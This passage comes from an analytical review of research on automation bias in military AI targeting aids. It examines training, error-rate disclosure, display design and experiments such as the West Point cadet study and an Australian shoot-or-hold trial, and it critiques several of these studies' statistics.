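If the aid flags 14 percent of everyone it observes, the base rate is 5 percent. But a platoon might observe only 100 people. With a true base rate of 5 percent, the aid could easily flag anywhere from 7 to 21 of them by chance, which would suggest a base rate between zero and about 14 percent. With 1,000 people, the estimate would fall between about 2 and 8 percent.

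Even then, the calculation depends on error rates from somebody else's test. If the aid flags 14 percent of harmless people in this valley, the same number of flags would mean that there are no hostile people there. Statistical training would help a soldier recognise that he needs a local error rate. If nobody can give him one, he should treat the flag as a reason to look more closely rather than turn it into a probability.

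## Does training about automation reduce over-reliance?

A soldier who understands base rates can still fail to open the video. Teaching him about the aid itself is a more direct remedy. Instructors could warn him about automation bias, explain how the software works, tell him how often it is wrong, or let him practise with an aid that makes mistakes. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly on students, pilots and doctors, and some work better than others.

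### Warnings about automation bias

A brief warning does little to reduce over-reliance. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives further results from the 1999 flight simulator experiment, in which researchers told students that the computer could be wrong but the instruments could not. The computer made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them, or 65 percent. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

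The computer's recommendations were right 94 percent of the time, but the students put the figure at about 82 percent. They still followed its recommendations when an instrument they knew to be accurate showed that the computer was wrong, so overrating the computer does not explain their behaviour. A course that merely lowered soldiers' opinion of a targeting aid might therefore leave their behaviour unchanged.

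Making people ignore the computer would also have been a mistake, because students with it responded correctly to 89 of the experiment's 100 events and students without it to 84. Its good prompts gained them about 11 correct responses in 88 ordinary events, and its 12 failures lost them about six. On average, a failure lost about four times as many correct responses as a good prompt gained. On these figures, the students would have done better without the computer only if it had failed in more than about one event in five.

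Skitka's group later tested a fuller warning on individuals and two-person crews. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) reports that training about automation bias and the errors it causes reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and that adding a second person reduced neither. According to *Check the box!*, a study of hiring software that reviews this experiment, the instructions also encouraged people to verify the system's output. That encouragement may have helped more than teaching them about the bias.

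It makes sense that a warning would reduce one kind of error and not the other. When the tablet vibrates, a trained soldier may remember to check the alert, but he gets no such cue when the drone misses a fourth man. To avoid that error, he would have to keep searching the trail himself for as long as the drone was in the air, even though the drone was supposed to do that work for him.

Professionals seem to gain even less from warnings. In 2001, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues reported a companion study of airline pilots in which neither training about automation bias nor on-screen prompts to verify made a difference. Pilots already learn to cross-check their instruments, so one more reminder may have added little.

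*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that warns doctors about prescribing errors, concludes that attempts to counter the bias have so far had little success. Researchers have found that people who check more make fewer commission errors, but some people follow the aid even after opening all the information that would show it is wrong. An order to watch the video before requesting a strike would therefore probably work better if it listed specific things to look for, such as tools, weapons and children.

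### Explaining how the software works

Eichler and Thompson expect that a soldier who knows roughly how a program reaches its answer will notice what the program has left out. A 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gives some idea of how much protection a general course offers. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. This group scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those who received sound advice.

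Bad advice still influenced the physicians after twenty hours of teaching. But because all of them had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Knowing the task well gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent, so they still misjudged most of the images when the suggestion was wrong.

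An experienced radiologist can see for herself what is on the image. The soldier's equivalent would be knowing how people in the valley dress, what they carry and when they go to the fields. The soldier in Eichler and Thompson's own example, who recognises how local fighters dress, relies mostly on this kind of knowledge and on only one fact about the software.

The largest study of AI knowledge and reliance suggests that a little teaching could even increase over-reliance. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their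 answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

They also measured each person's familiarity with AI (having heard or read about it), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (programming and use of AI applications). They estimated how often people changed their answer after advice from the algorithm, adjusting for education, age and other differences.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
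|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to beginners' overconfidence. People who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little think they understand it, and people who know a lot also know its limits. If they are right, a half-day course for every soldier might move many of them from wariness to overconfidence.

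There is little evidence for the right-hand side of the curve, because only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The equation behind the last row of the table gives 16 percent only at a combined score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9, where it gives about 19 percent. So the participants with the strongest AI background relied on the algorithm about as much as those with none.

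Many people also had good reason to change their answers on advice, since on average they got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options. A better measure is how often a change turned a wrong answer into a right one. Among people who did badly in practice, that share rose from about 50 percent for those with the weakest AI background to nearly 70 percent for those with the strongest, which is what appropriate reliance would look like. But people weren't assigned to learn about AI, and those who had learned about it may simply have been more attentive or better at the task.

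### Telling users how often the aid is wrong

A soldier can use an aid's error rate without understanding its software. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this in 2009 on an aid meant to prevent soldiers from shooting their own side. Such an aid sends a signal, and friendly troops' equipment replies. If it gets no reply, it reports "unknown", and the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier with a broken transponder.

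In a simulation, 24 people identified targets with an aid that was more reliable in some rounds than in others. The researchers told half of them how reliable it was and left the rest to work it out for themselves. The informed participants came closer than the others to adjusting their readiness to treat an "unknown" as an enemy as the aid's reliability justified.

In the same experiment, people's trust in the aid predicted how much they relied on it, but their belief about its reliability did not. Similarly, Skitka's students thought poorly of the computer but followed its advice anyway. Telling a soldier the aid's error rate can correct his opinion of it, but he may still act on how comfortable he feels with it.

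A vague statement about an algorithm's testing influences people much less than a number does. In the nine-country survey, Horowitz and Kahn described some algorithms as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still going through it. The better description raised the rate at which people changed their answers by less than two percentage points. It substantially affected people who already trusted AI more than average but hardly affected the rest. People who distrust AI in general are therefore likely to ignore good news about a particular aid, although they most need to hear it.

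The disclosed error rate also has to be local, because a soldier who had learned to rely on such rates would be worse off with one from another country.

### Practice with an aid that fails

Soldiers may check an aid more if they have seen it fail than if they have only heard that it can fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this idea in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process using an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that the aid might make mistakes.

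Participants who had experienced failures later looked at more of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, though still not all of them. When the aid finally gave a false diagnosis in the main test, those who followed it tended to have checked least. The experiment had so few participants that it could show a change in checking much more easily than a change in errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* lists exposure to failures among the measures that have had little success, which is fair if success means eliminating the errors.

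Soldiers may not see a good aid fail during ordinary practice. If an aid is right 94 percent of the time, a soldier needs 49 practice alerts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Instructors therefore have to plant failures. But if they make every third alert false, soldiers may expect the same in the field and start dismissing correct alerts. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling soldiers afterwards that the failure rate in training was deliberately high, and what the real rate is.

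Practice in which an aid makes no errors can also train people to trust it. Dratsch and colleagues made the AI correct on the first ten mammograms to build radiologists' trust in it. A manufacturer's demonstration or a well-rehearsed exercise could unintentionally have the same effect on a platoon.

A training ground can also provide immediate feedback, which, together with payment, helped Shaw and Nave's participants. An instructor knows which role-players on the trail are playing villagers and can tell the soldier within minutes.

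Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, wants units to rehearse missions in which the AI is unavailable, wrong or manipulated by the enemy. He compares this with map and compass training for days when satellite navigation fails. He also wants leaders to question the AI's output openly in front of their subordinates. This would help with the career pressure to accept that output, which no individual course can remove. Hay points out that a commander who overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong may look reckless, while one who follows it can say he used the best tool available. A soldier who has learned to spot a doubtful alert may therefore still accept it to protect his career.

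### What the Patriot crews needed

The most detailed military experience with this kind of training comes from the Patriot air-defence system. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the 2003 shootdowns partly to the units' habit of leaving Patriot in its automatic settings.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, helped the Army investigate what had gone wrong with the Patriot crews. In a 2017 account for a Washington think tank, he argued that supervising an automated weapon takes more skill than operating a manual one. The crew has little to do for long periods and must then recognise, within seconds, that the system has misread an unusual situation. The Patriot crews had mostly practised fixed drills, so they learned to carry out procedures quickly but got little experience of deciding when the system was wrong.

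Hawley wanted the Army to develop real expertise in its crews, which takes years in the same job. This is hard to reconcile with the Army's practice of regularly moving personnel to new posts, and with the hope that automation will let less experienced people do the work. In his view, a crew without that expertise supervises the system in name only, and the weapon is in effect fully automatic.

Training can also teach people to rely on automation when they should. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whose manual tells them to keep their hands off the controls during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The computer sets the angle of the aircraft more reliably than a pilot can, and a pilot who intervenes makes a crash more likely. The Navy can give this instruction with confidence because a catapult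 launch is nearly the same every time. Soldiers use targeting aids on new people in new places, so no manual can tell them in advance when to rely on the aid.

### The West Point cadets

A recent study appears much more encouraging about training. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the aircraft task from the nine-country survey to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They had invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course and offered a few bonus points for taking part. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

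Each participant did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten rounds under time pressure. The main analysis covers only the five easier rounds, and among those only the ones with advice from an algorithm. In the easier rounds, the picture showed enough for a careful person to check the answer. Kahn and colleagues counted changing a right answer to follow wrong advice as automation bias, and not following right advice as algorithm aversion. Cadets showed automation bias in 3.9 percent of rounds and the public in 9.0 percent. Algorithm aversion was almost equal, at 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public.

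The aversion figures cannot show how often cadets rejected correct advice, because they seem to include every easier round with an algorithm's advice, even those in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an algorithm's advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should have been about 524 such rounds, and the study counts 516. A cadet who was right and heard the algorithm agree had nothing to change, but would apparently count as rejecting correct advice.

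The numbers support this reading. About half of the advice was right, or roughly 258 recommendations. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, and at that rate they would have disagreed with only about 59 of the correct recommendations. The study reports 229 cases of algorithm aversion, so most of these must have been cases where the cadet agreed with the advice. The figures therefore do not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that aversion was far more common than bias in both groups.

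The automation bias figures are more reliable. They look low because they include rounds in which the advice was right or the participant had already made the same mistake. The table narrows the comparison step by step. The last row is an estimate that assumes people were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
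| Followed wrong advice, among all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, among rounds with wrong advice | about 8% | about 18% |
| Gave up a right answer, among rounds where wrong advice contradicted one | about 10% | about 35% |

On the last measure, the cadets did more than three times as well as the young members of the public in the comparison group. One possible reason, based on the first row, is that the comparison group was practically guessing. A cadet who has recognised the shape of a wing has a reason to reject an algorithm's advice, but someone who is guessing may sensibly accept it, especially if the algorithm has been extensively tested.

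Kahn and colleagues tried to adjust for this by taking practice scores, age, sex, AI background and opinions of AI into account. The odds that a cadet would follow wrong advice were still about 60 percent lower. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, since someone who guesses will get at least four right almost one time in five. The adjustment therefore probably leaves part of the difference in skill uncorrected.

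The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers told them that an adviser had been extensively tested as when they said testing was still going on, whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person. The young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-judged confidence. It would be outside the experiment, but the tested advisers in the experiment were no more accurate than the others. Relying on such statements will serve cadets well if what the army tells them is true, but the Patriot crews also believed what the army had taught them about their system.

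The cadets' opinions about AI were also more discriminating than the public's. They were both more enthusiastic about its benefits and more worried about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public tended to agree.

The procedure probably made bias less likely in both groups, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas the soldier on the trail sees the score first. The experiment also could not measure omission errors, because participants who received no advice could not revise their answers.

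### Did training make the difference?

The study compares West Point cadets with a public sample that differed from them in many ways, because the academy did not assign some cadets to learn about AI and others to go without. The academy chooses its students, and fewer than half of the cadets invited to the study took part. Men made up 72 percent of the cadets and 43 percent of the public sample, and 59 percent of the cadets studied science or engineering, compared with 36 percent of the public sample. Cadets may also have tried harder at identifying enemy aircraft than people filling in an online survey, because the task is close to their future profession.

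The public also answered in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, while the cadets answered in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because the average person's understanding of AI has changed little since. But they also say that the spread of AI tools after 2022 undoubtedly contributed to the cadets' higher scores for AI background. The gap might have been smaller if the cadets had been compared with young people surveyed in 2025 who had no military education.

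If lessons about AI explained the result, people with a stronger AI background should have followed wrong advice less often. The study's analysis found no detectable difference by AI background, but it tested only for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a curve like the one in the nine-country survey. Even such a curve would not clearly imply lower reliance among the cadets. In the survey's equation, reliance on the algorithm peaks at a combined score of about 0.42, and the cadets averaged 0.41. In the survey's unadjusted averages, reliance peaks at around 0.2, which would put the cadets well past the peak. Neither comparison is exact because the two studies calculate the score slightly differently.

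Kahn and colleagues' claims about training vary in strength across their paper. In the introduction, they say that West Point's training makes appropriate use of AI more likely but that they "cannot definitively prove" it. In the abstract, they say the findings "suggest" that military education and exposure to AI can shape how AI affects war and peace. In the conclusion, they say that militaries with extensive training "can decrease the risk of automation bias".

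The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* expresses no doubt, but Horowitz is more careful in the article. He says the study suggests that training "could be effective", and that the cadets' education is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The academy could test the claim fairly easily by randomly assigning cadets to take an AI course in either the autumn or the spring. Researchers could then give everyone the aircraft task after the autumn course and before the spring one. Both groups would have passed the same selection and had the same military training, apart from the course.

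### What armed forces teach

West Point now teaches AI to every cadet, including those who study literature or politics. The curriculum moves from basic concepts to practical work with AI tools, and the academy made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. These cadets will become officers, but the soldier who launches a drone is more likely to be enlisted and never to have attended the academy.

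The Pentagon's 2020 AI education strategy divides its workforce into those who lead, drive, create, facilitate, embed or employ AI, and plans to teach each group differently through online courses, live classes and projects at work. Soldiers who use targeting aids belong to the last group, the end users. They need to know less about AI in general than the other groups do, but more about the particular aid they use.

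Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI by October 2024. It calls on them to train the people who use such systems, or approve their use, to understand the systems' limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Japan's air force has also stressed the need for "literacy education". Such documents seldom specify what the training should cover or how to tell whether it worked.

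In December 2025 the US Army also announced a new career field, 49B, for officers who specialise in AI and machine learning. They are to receive graduate-level education and learn to build, deploy and maintain AI systems.

These officers come closest to the application translators whom Eichler and Thompson proposed in 2020. They have the technical knowledge a translator would need, and they are soldiers like the people who use the software. But the translators' main job was to teach the soldiers in their unit, and an officer who spends the day building systems at a headquarters does little teaching for a platoon. Eichler and Thompson also had sergeants in mind for the role, but sergeants cannot join an officers' career field.

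The experiments give some support for placing a teacher inside the unit. Someone who knew both the aid and the area where the unit operates could tell soldiers the aid's local error rate, introduce failures into exercises and discuss the results immediately, and adapt explanations to the listeners. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. But no experiment has tested such a teacher, and the one result that favours general AI education comes from cadets whom no experimenter had assigned to receive it.

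Hay doubts that findings from civilians will carry over to soldiers who are exhausted and in danger. He wants the Army to run its own experiments at its combat training centres, where researchers could vary sleep, stress and pace and measure how soldiers' use of AI changes. He also wants them to compare on-screen confidence scores with ranked lists and colour-coded indicators.

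## Labels compared with information in experiments

An army can change what a soldier's tablet shows instead of training him. French would want the tablet to describe the three men and leave him to decide whether they are hostile. Her argument is mainly moral, but it also suggests a testable prediction that people will cope better with an aid's mistakes when it gives them information rather than a verdict.

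### Four stages of automation

Researchers often sort automated aids by the stage of a task they help with. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do more or less of the work at each stage. When it helps to choose an action, for example, it can list every option, recommend one, or go ahead unless someone objects. They stress that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace them.

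The imagined drone helps at three of these stages. Its video and the men's position are part of information gathering. The 59 percent is part of analysis, because software has combined location, activity and appearance to estimate something no sensor can detect. The strike option helps only slightly with choosing an action, because the tablet lists it beside two alternatives and recommends none of them. If the tablet highlighted the strike option whenever a score passed 90, that would be a recommendation.

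A description is harder to categorise as a label or as information. "Three adult men" sounds like plain information, but a program had to classify shapes in the video before it could display those words. "One carrying a rifle" takes more interpretation than "one carrying a long object". French's distinction between reporting what is visible and concluding what someone is therefore falls within the analysis stage. Most experimenters have studied a different distinction, between analysing a situation and recommending what to do about it.

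### When the aid is wrong

In an early comparison from 1990, Crocoll and Coury had participants identify aircraft in a simulated air-defence task and decide whether to engage them. Some participants received an aid's identification of the aircraft, and others received its recommendation about what to do. Both kinds of help were useful when the aid was right, but when it was wrong, performance suffered more among participants given recommendations.

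Sarter and Schroeder found a similar pattern in 2001 among 27 pilots in a flight simulator. Ice on the wings or the tail can make an aircraft stall, but the two stalls call for nearly opposite responses, so acting on the wrong diagnosis makes matters worse. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display of where the ice was, and nine had a display with instructions for responding. Accurate help of either kind improved how pilots handled the ice. With inaccurate help, pilots did worse than those without an aid, and performance fell most among those who received instructions.

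Neither experiment tested a plain description. The name of an aircraft, the location of the ice and a hostility score are all conclusions drawn by a program. The results therefore suggest that a wrong label does less damage than a wrong instruction, but they don't show whether a wrong description would do less damage than a wrong label.

People coped better with a wrong diagnosis than with a wrong instruction, even when the diagnosis, such as the identity of an aircraft or the location of ice, pointed to a particular response. A short step from diagnosis to action may be enough to give people a chance to notice that something is wrong. This weakens a possible defence of French's position, that soldiers will treat "hostile" as an instruction because they believe they may shoot anyone who is hostile.

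By the same reasoning, a description should protect the soldier even better, because he then has to take two steps. But he can make a mistake at each step. The British intelligence analysts who assessed a detainee made large errors when they combined the evidence themselves, and a well-calibrated program would probably have done better. Withholding the label reduces errors only if the soldier catches more of the program's mistakes than he adds.

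Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman came closer to comparing advice with plain information in 2007. Their 18 participants had to match enemy units with friendly artillery within seconds. One version of the aid listed the possible pairings and the distances between them, while three others ranked the pairings, gave a shortlist or named the best one. The aid was right 80 percent of the time in some sessions and 60 percent in others. When the more reliable aid was wrong, accuracy fell more with all three kinds of advice than with the list. There was no such difference with the less reliable aid.

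Participants may have seen the poorer aid fail too often to depend on it. If so, advice becomes most dangerous once it is good enough to trust, and an army that tested only a crude prototype would miss the danger.

A recommendation can still be worth having if it improves decisions when it is right. Suppose replacing a diagnosis with a recommendation adds two correct decisions per 100 when the aid is right and loses 20 per 100 when it is wrong. The recommendation is then better overall only if the aid is wrong less than once in 11 cases. If the recommendation adds no correct decisions when the aid is right, the diagnosis is better at any error rate above zero. Sarter and Schroeder therefore prefer diagnoses in high-risk work unless designers can count on a perfectly reliable aid.

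In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people performed worse when the automation failed and were less aware of what was going on. These harms were most likely when an aid went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. This result is awkward for French, because a hostility score analyses information but doesn't choose an action.

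Some specialists doubt that such results apply outside the laboratory. In a reply to David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models based on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want researchers to work on the problems that designers of real systems face. A platoon is a complex system whose soldiers also respond to orders, fear and each other, and the four stages include none of these.

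### Highlighting people without naming them

Many displays mark a person without indicating who he is. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), Gardony and colleagues tested such marks on 41 US soldiers in virtual reality, before their experiment with bars and dots. As in that experiment, each soldier had to judge whether an approaching figure was a friend or an enemy from its camouflage. He also had to report civilians who appeared at nearby windows. In different rounds, he saw no overlay, a yellow box around the figure, or a soft yellow glow. At any given moment, the overlays also marked three or four civilians by mistake.

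Neither overlay measurably changed how often the soldiers confused friends with enemies. They were wrong about 7 percent of the time when the pattern was clear and 50 percent when it was an almost even mixture of the friend and enemy patterns. With the box, they let the figure come to 25 metres before deciding, compared with about 28 metres without an overlay. Gardony's team was not surprised by the result, because the overlays gave no clue to the figure's identity and did not help soldiers spot it sooner.

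The soldiers reported 87.5 percent of the civilians who appeared at the windows, so the overlays did not clearly distract them from looking there. But the civilians appeared in most rounds and at one of only four windows, which made them much easier to anticipate than a fourth man on a trail whom a drone had overlooked.

A highlight can convey a figure's identity even if its designers do not intend it to. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson showed this in 2017 with 28 soldiers and an aid that highlighted human figures in a virtual environment without naming their identities. The aid detected hostile figures more often than friendly ones in some rounds and did the reverse in others, so a highlight was evidence about whether a figure was hostile or friendly.

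Suppose an aid highlights 80 percent of hostile figures and 40 percent of friendly ones, and the two groups are equal in number. A highlighted figure then has a 67 percent chance of being hostile, and an unhighlighted one has a 25 percent chance. The highlight therefore gives the same information as a hostility score of 67 percent, but the screen doesn't show the number.

The soldiers shifted their judgements of highlighted figures in the direction of the aid's bias, though by less than the bias justified. The aid also helped them detect more figures, especially at night, and better tell friend from foe when a figure was highlighted.

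This complicates French's distinction. An army could remove every label from the tablet, and the program could still convey a classification by highlighting some people and not others. A detector trained mainly on pictures of armed fighters might do this without anyone planning it. Reiner and colleagues suggest telling soldiers about any known bias, which would at least let them question a label that would otherwise be hidden.

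False highlights can also hurt performance more than missing ones. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) had 140 students and online workers search pictures of grassland for tanks. An aid placed a tank icon above each tank it detected, but it left real tanks unmarked for some participants and put icons above houses for others. The aid made the same number of errors in both groups, but the false icons hurt performance more. Errors also had a larger effect when the vehicles were far away.

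Participants' performance changed more than their trust in the aid or their perceived workload. Monfort and colleagues infer that soldiers may not realise how much a display's errors affect them. A commander who asked for a lower threshold so that the drone missed nobody would get more false alarms, which were the more damaging kind of error in this experiment. However, the participants were looking for vehicles and faced no risk if they clicked on a house.

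### Showing how reliable the aid is

If a display does include a label, designers can also show how reliable the label is. In 2011, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested several ways of showing the reliability of an aid that identifies soldiers in combat. They compared a pie chart with a mesh pattern, and they either combined the reliability with the identification or displayed it separately. Their results favoured combining the reliability with the identification. A soldier who has to look elsewhere for the reliability may act on the identification alone.

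The bar and the dots in the 2024 experiment showed such information directly above a person. With either display, soldiers were no longer cautious about calling a figure an enemy when it started 75 metres away, but they remained cautious when it started 50 metres away. At the shorter distance, with unmixed camouflage, 5 to 10 percent of their "enemy" decisions were wrong, depending on the display, compared with 27 to 34 percent of their "friendly" decisions. Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted their own eyes when they could see well and relied more on the display when they could not.

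This experiment comes closest to testing French's distinction. The readout ran from 0 (certainly friendly) to 100 (certainly enemy), and in the comparison rounds the soldiers had only a plain box and their own view. The results therefore give some support to the worry that a percentage can make soldiers more ready to call someone an enemy.

But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the label. The readout gave soldiers both extra evidence and a verdict, and they never received that evidence as a description, such as how closely the camouflage matched each side's pattern. They also had to identify a uniform rather than judge a stranger's intent.

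### The Australian shoot-or-hold experiment

In an Australian Army paper, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) compared decisions to shoot with and without labels. They asked 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to imagine operating a remote-controlled gun 500 metres from a checkpoint. In the scenario, the trainees had to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission in an area where civilians also carried weapons, and could open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and clicked a mouse to shoot.

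In one series of clips, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin and produced either a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman walked past and produced either a gun or a phone. The researchers counted it as correct to shoot someone with a weapon and to spare someone with a camera or phone.

Each scene came in three versions, one with correct labels, one with incorrect labels and one with none. The researchers made the labels themselves to imitate Athena AI, a commercial program that draws boxes around objects on a screen and names them.

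The first 54 cadets saw clear footage, and the labels had no detectable effect on their decisions. The researchers suspected that the scenes were too easy, so they darkened and blurred the footage for another 27 cadets. The labels still had no statistically significant effect. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| Footage | Correct labels | No labels | Incorrect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
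| Clear | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

These percentages must cover all the clips, although Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute them to the cabin scenes alone. Each row averages to the overall result for both series, and the paper gives much lower accuracy for the cabin scenes.

The experiment could have detected a large effect but not a small one. Each figure in the first row is based on about 216 decisions. Even if every decision were independent, the true difference could be anything from 5 points in favour of incorrect labels to 10 points in favour of correct ones. The range is wider for the blurred footage. The result is hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the 38-point gap in Skitka's flight simulator, but labels could still change one decision in 20, which would matter a great deal if each mistake killed someone.

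#### Were the cadets reluctant to shoot?

The cadets' most common mistake was to shoot people who held a camera. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when a person in military clothes was incorrectly labeled, cadets viewing clear footage correctly shot the person if he held a rifle 94 percent of the time, but spared him if he held a camera only 32 percent of the time. In blurred footage, the figure for the camera fell to 20 percent. The researchers think the camera's unusual shape confused the cadets.

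The paper nevertheless concludes that cadets tended to hesitate before firing. It reports that in the clear footage they were right 96.1 percent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 percent of the time when they should have shot. These figures cannot be correct as described. Half the scenes contained a weapon, so the figures imply an overall accuracy of 82.5 percent, but the paper reports 77.6 percent.

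The numbers do fit if 96.1 percent of the cadets' decisions to hold fire and 68.9 percent of their decisions to shoot were right. In that case, the cadets fired in about 68 percent of the clear clips and shot about 42 percent of the people holding a camera or a phone. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues appear to have confused the share of shots that were right with the share of armed people whom the cadets shot, which is a version of the inverse fallacy.

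The Australian researchers analysed correct decisions, not how often cadets fired with and without labels. Their main result could therefore have missed an effect of labels on cadets' readiness to fire. If labels led cadets to shoot more armed people and more unarmed people, the two changes could have cancelled each other out, leaving cadets right as often as before. The readouts in the 2024 virtual-reality experiment had a similar effect on soldiers.

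#### Why the labels may have had no effect

The cadets had good reason to ignore the labels. Half of the labels were wrong, so they were no better than a coin toss for telling a camera from a rifle. Ignoring such an aid counts as appropriate reliance. The experiment cannot show what cadets would do with an aid that was right nine times in ten.

The researchers had also told the cadets that labels could be wrong. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a journal article on the same experiment by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, suggests that this warning may have made the cadets sceptical. It adds that people may feel more comfortable relying on their own eyes than on an unfamiliar technology. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the AI after they saw its first mistake.

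The scenes were also simple. The same actors reappeared, the enemy behaved in an obviously hostile way, and some cadets felt no urgency because the clips were slow. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments use ambiguous behaviour, more people on screen and less time. They also suggest using labels that are right 80 percent of the time and displaying the AI's confidence.

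Some cadets did feel that the labels affected their decisions. With the blurred footage, 45 percent of responses about incorrect labels reported a negative effect and 22 percent a positive one. For correct labels, 38 percent reported a positive effect and 25 percent a negative one. The researchers think cadets liked labels that agreed with what they already believed, whether or not the labels were right. The cadets were also highly confident even when they were wrong, and more so with blurred footage than with clear.

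The researchers conclude that some of the ethical concern about such labels is premature and some of the optimism may be unfounded. Their earlier pilot study had suggested that labels have some influence. Neither result bears directly on French's objection, because these labels named objects or indicated whether someone was armed. "Rifle" is closer to the information she would allow than to the verdict "hostile", and the cadets still had to judge the person's intent themselves.

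### How far the results support French

| Experiments | What the researchers compared | Do the results support separating labels from information? |
|---|---|---|
| Crocoll and Coury; Sarter and Schroeder | A diagnosis and an instruction | Only by analogy, since the diagnosis was itself a label |
| Rovira and colleagues | A list of distances and ranked choices | Partly, but only with the more reliable aid, and the choices were advice |
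| Onnasch and colleagues | Different stages of automation | No, the main risk began with choosing actions |
| Reiner and colleagues | Highlights with different biases | No, a highlight could work as a label |
| Gardony and colleagues, 2024 | A percentage-style readout and a plain box | Partly, for distant figures |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Names of objects and no names | No, they found no significant effect |

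None of these researchers compared labeling people with a percentage to describing the cues behind that percentage. To do so, they would need one program that made the same mistakes for every soldier, and three displays. Some soldiers would read "three adults on the road, one carrying a long object", others would see only "59 percent hostile", and a third group would see both. The researchers would count strikes on harmless people, strikes on hostile people and requests for a closer look.

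Such an experiment is feasible. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the rate of wrongful strikes from 30 to 20 percent, researchers would need about 290 independent decisions about harmless people in each group. They would need more if each soldier made many decisions, because decisions by the same soldier tend to be similar.

### Judging before the score appears

Designers could also keep the score but change when the soldier sees it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in 2021 with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredients to replace to cut carbohydrates. Some immediately saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click to request it. Taken together, the three delaying designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions.

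Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also worked better for people who enjoy thinking hard. Soldiers ordered to use a display they dislike could still enter a careless first answer to make the score appear, and an army cannot easily prevent this.

Judging first can also make people too reluctant to change their minds. In 2022, Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional reading before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Similarly, a soldier who has already entered "farmers" may see no need to pass the track to the larger aircraft. The extra step did not slow the radiologists down.

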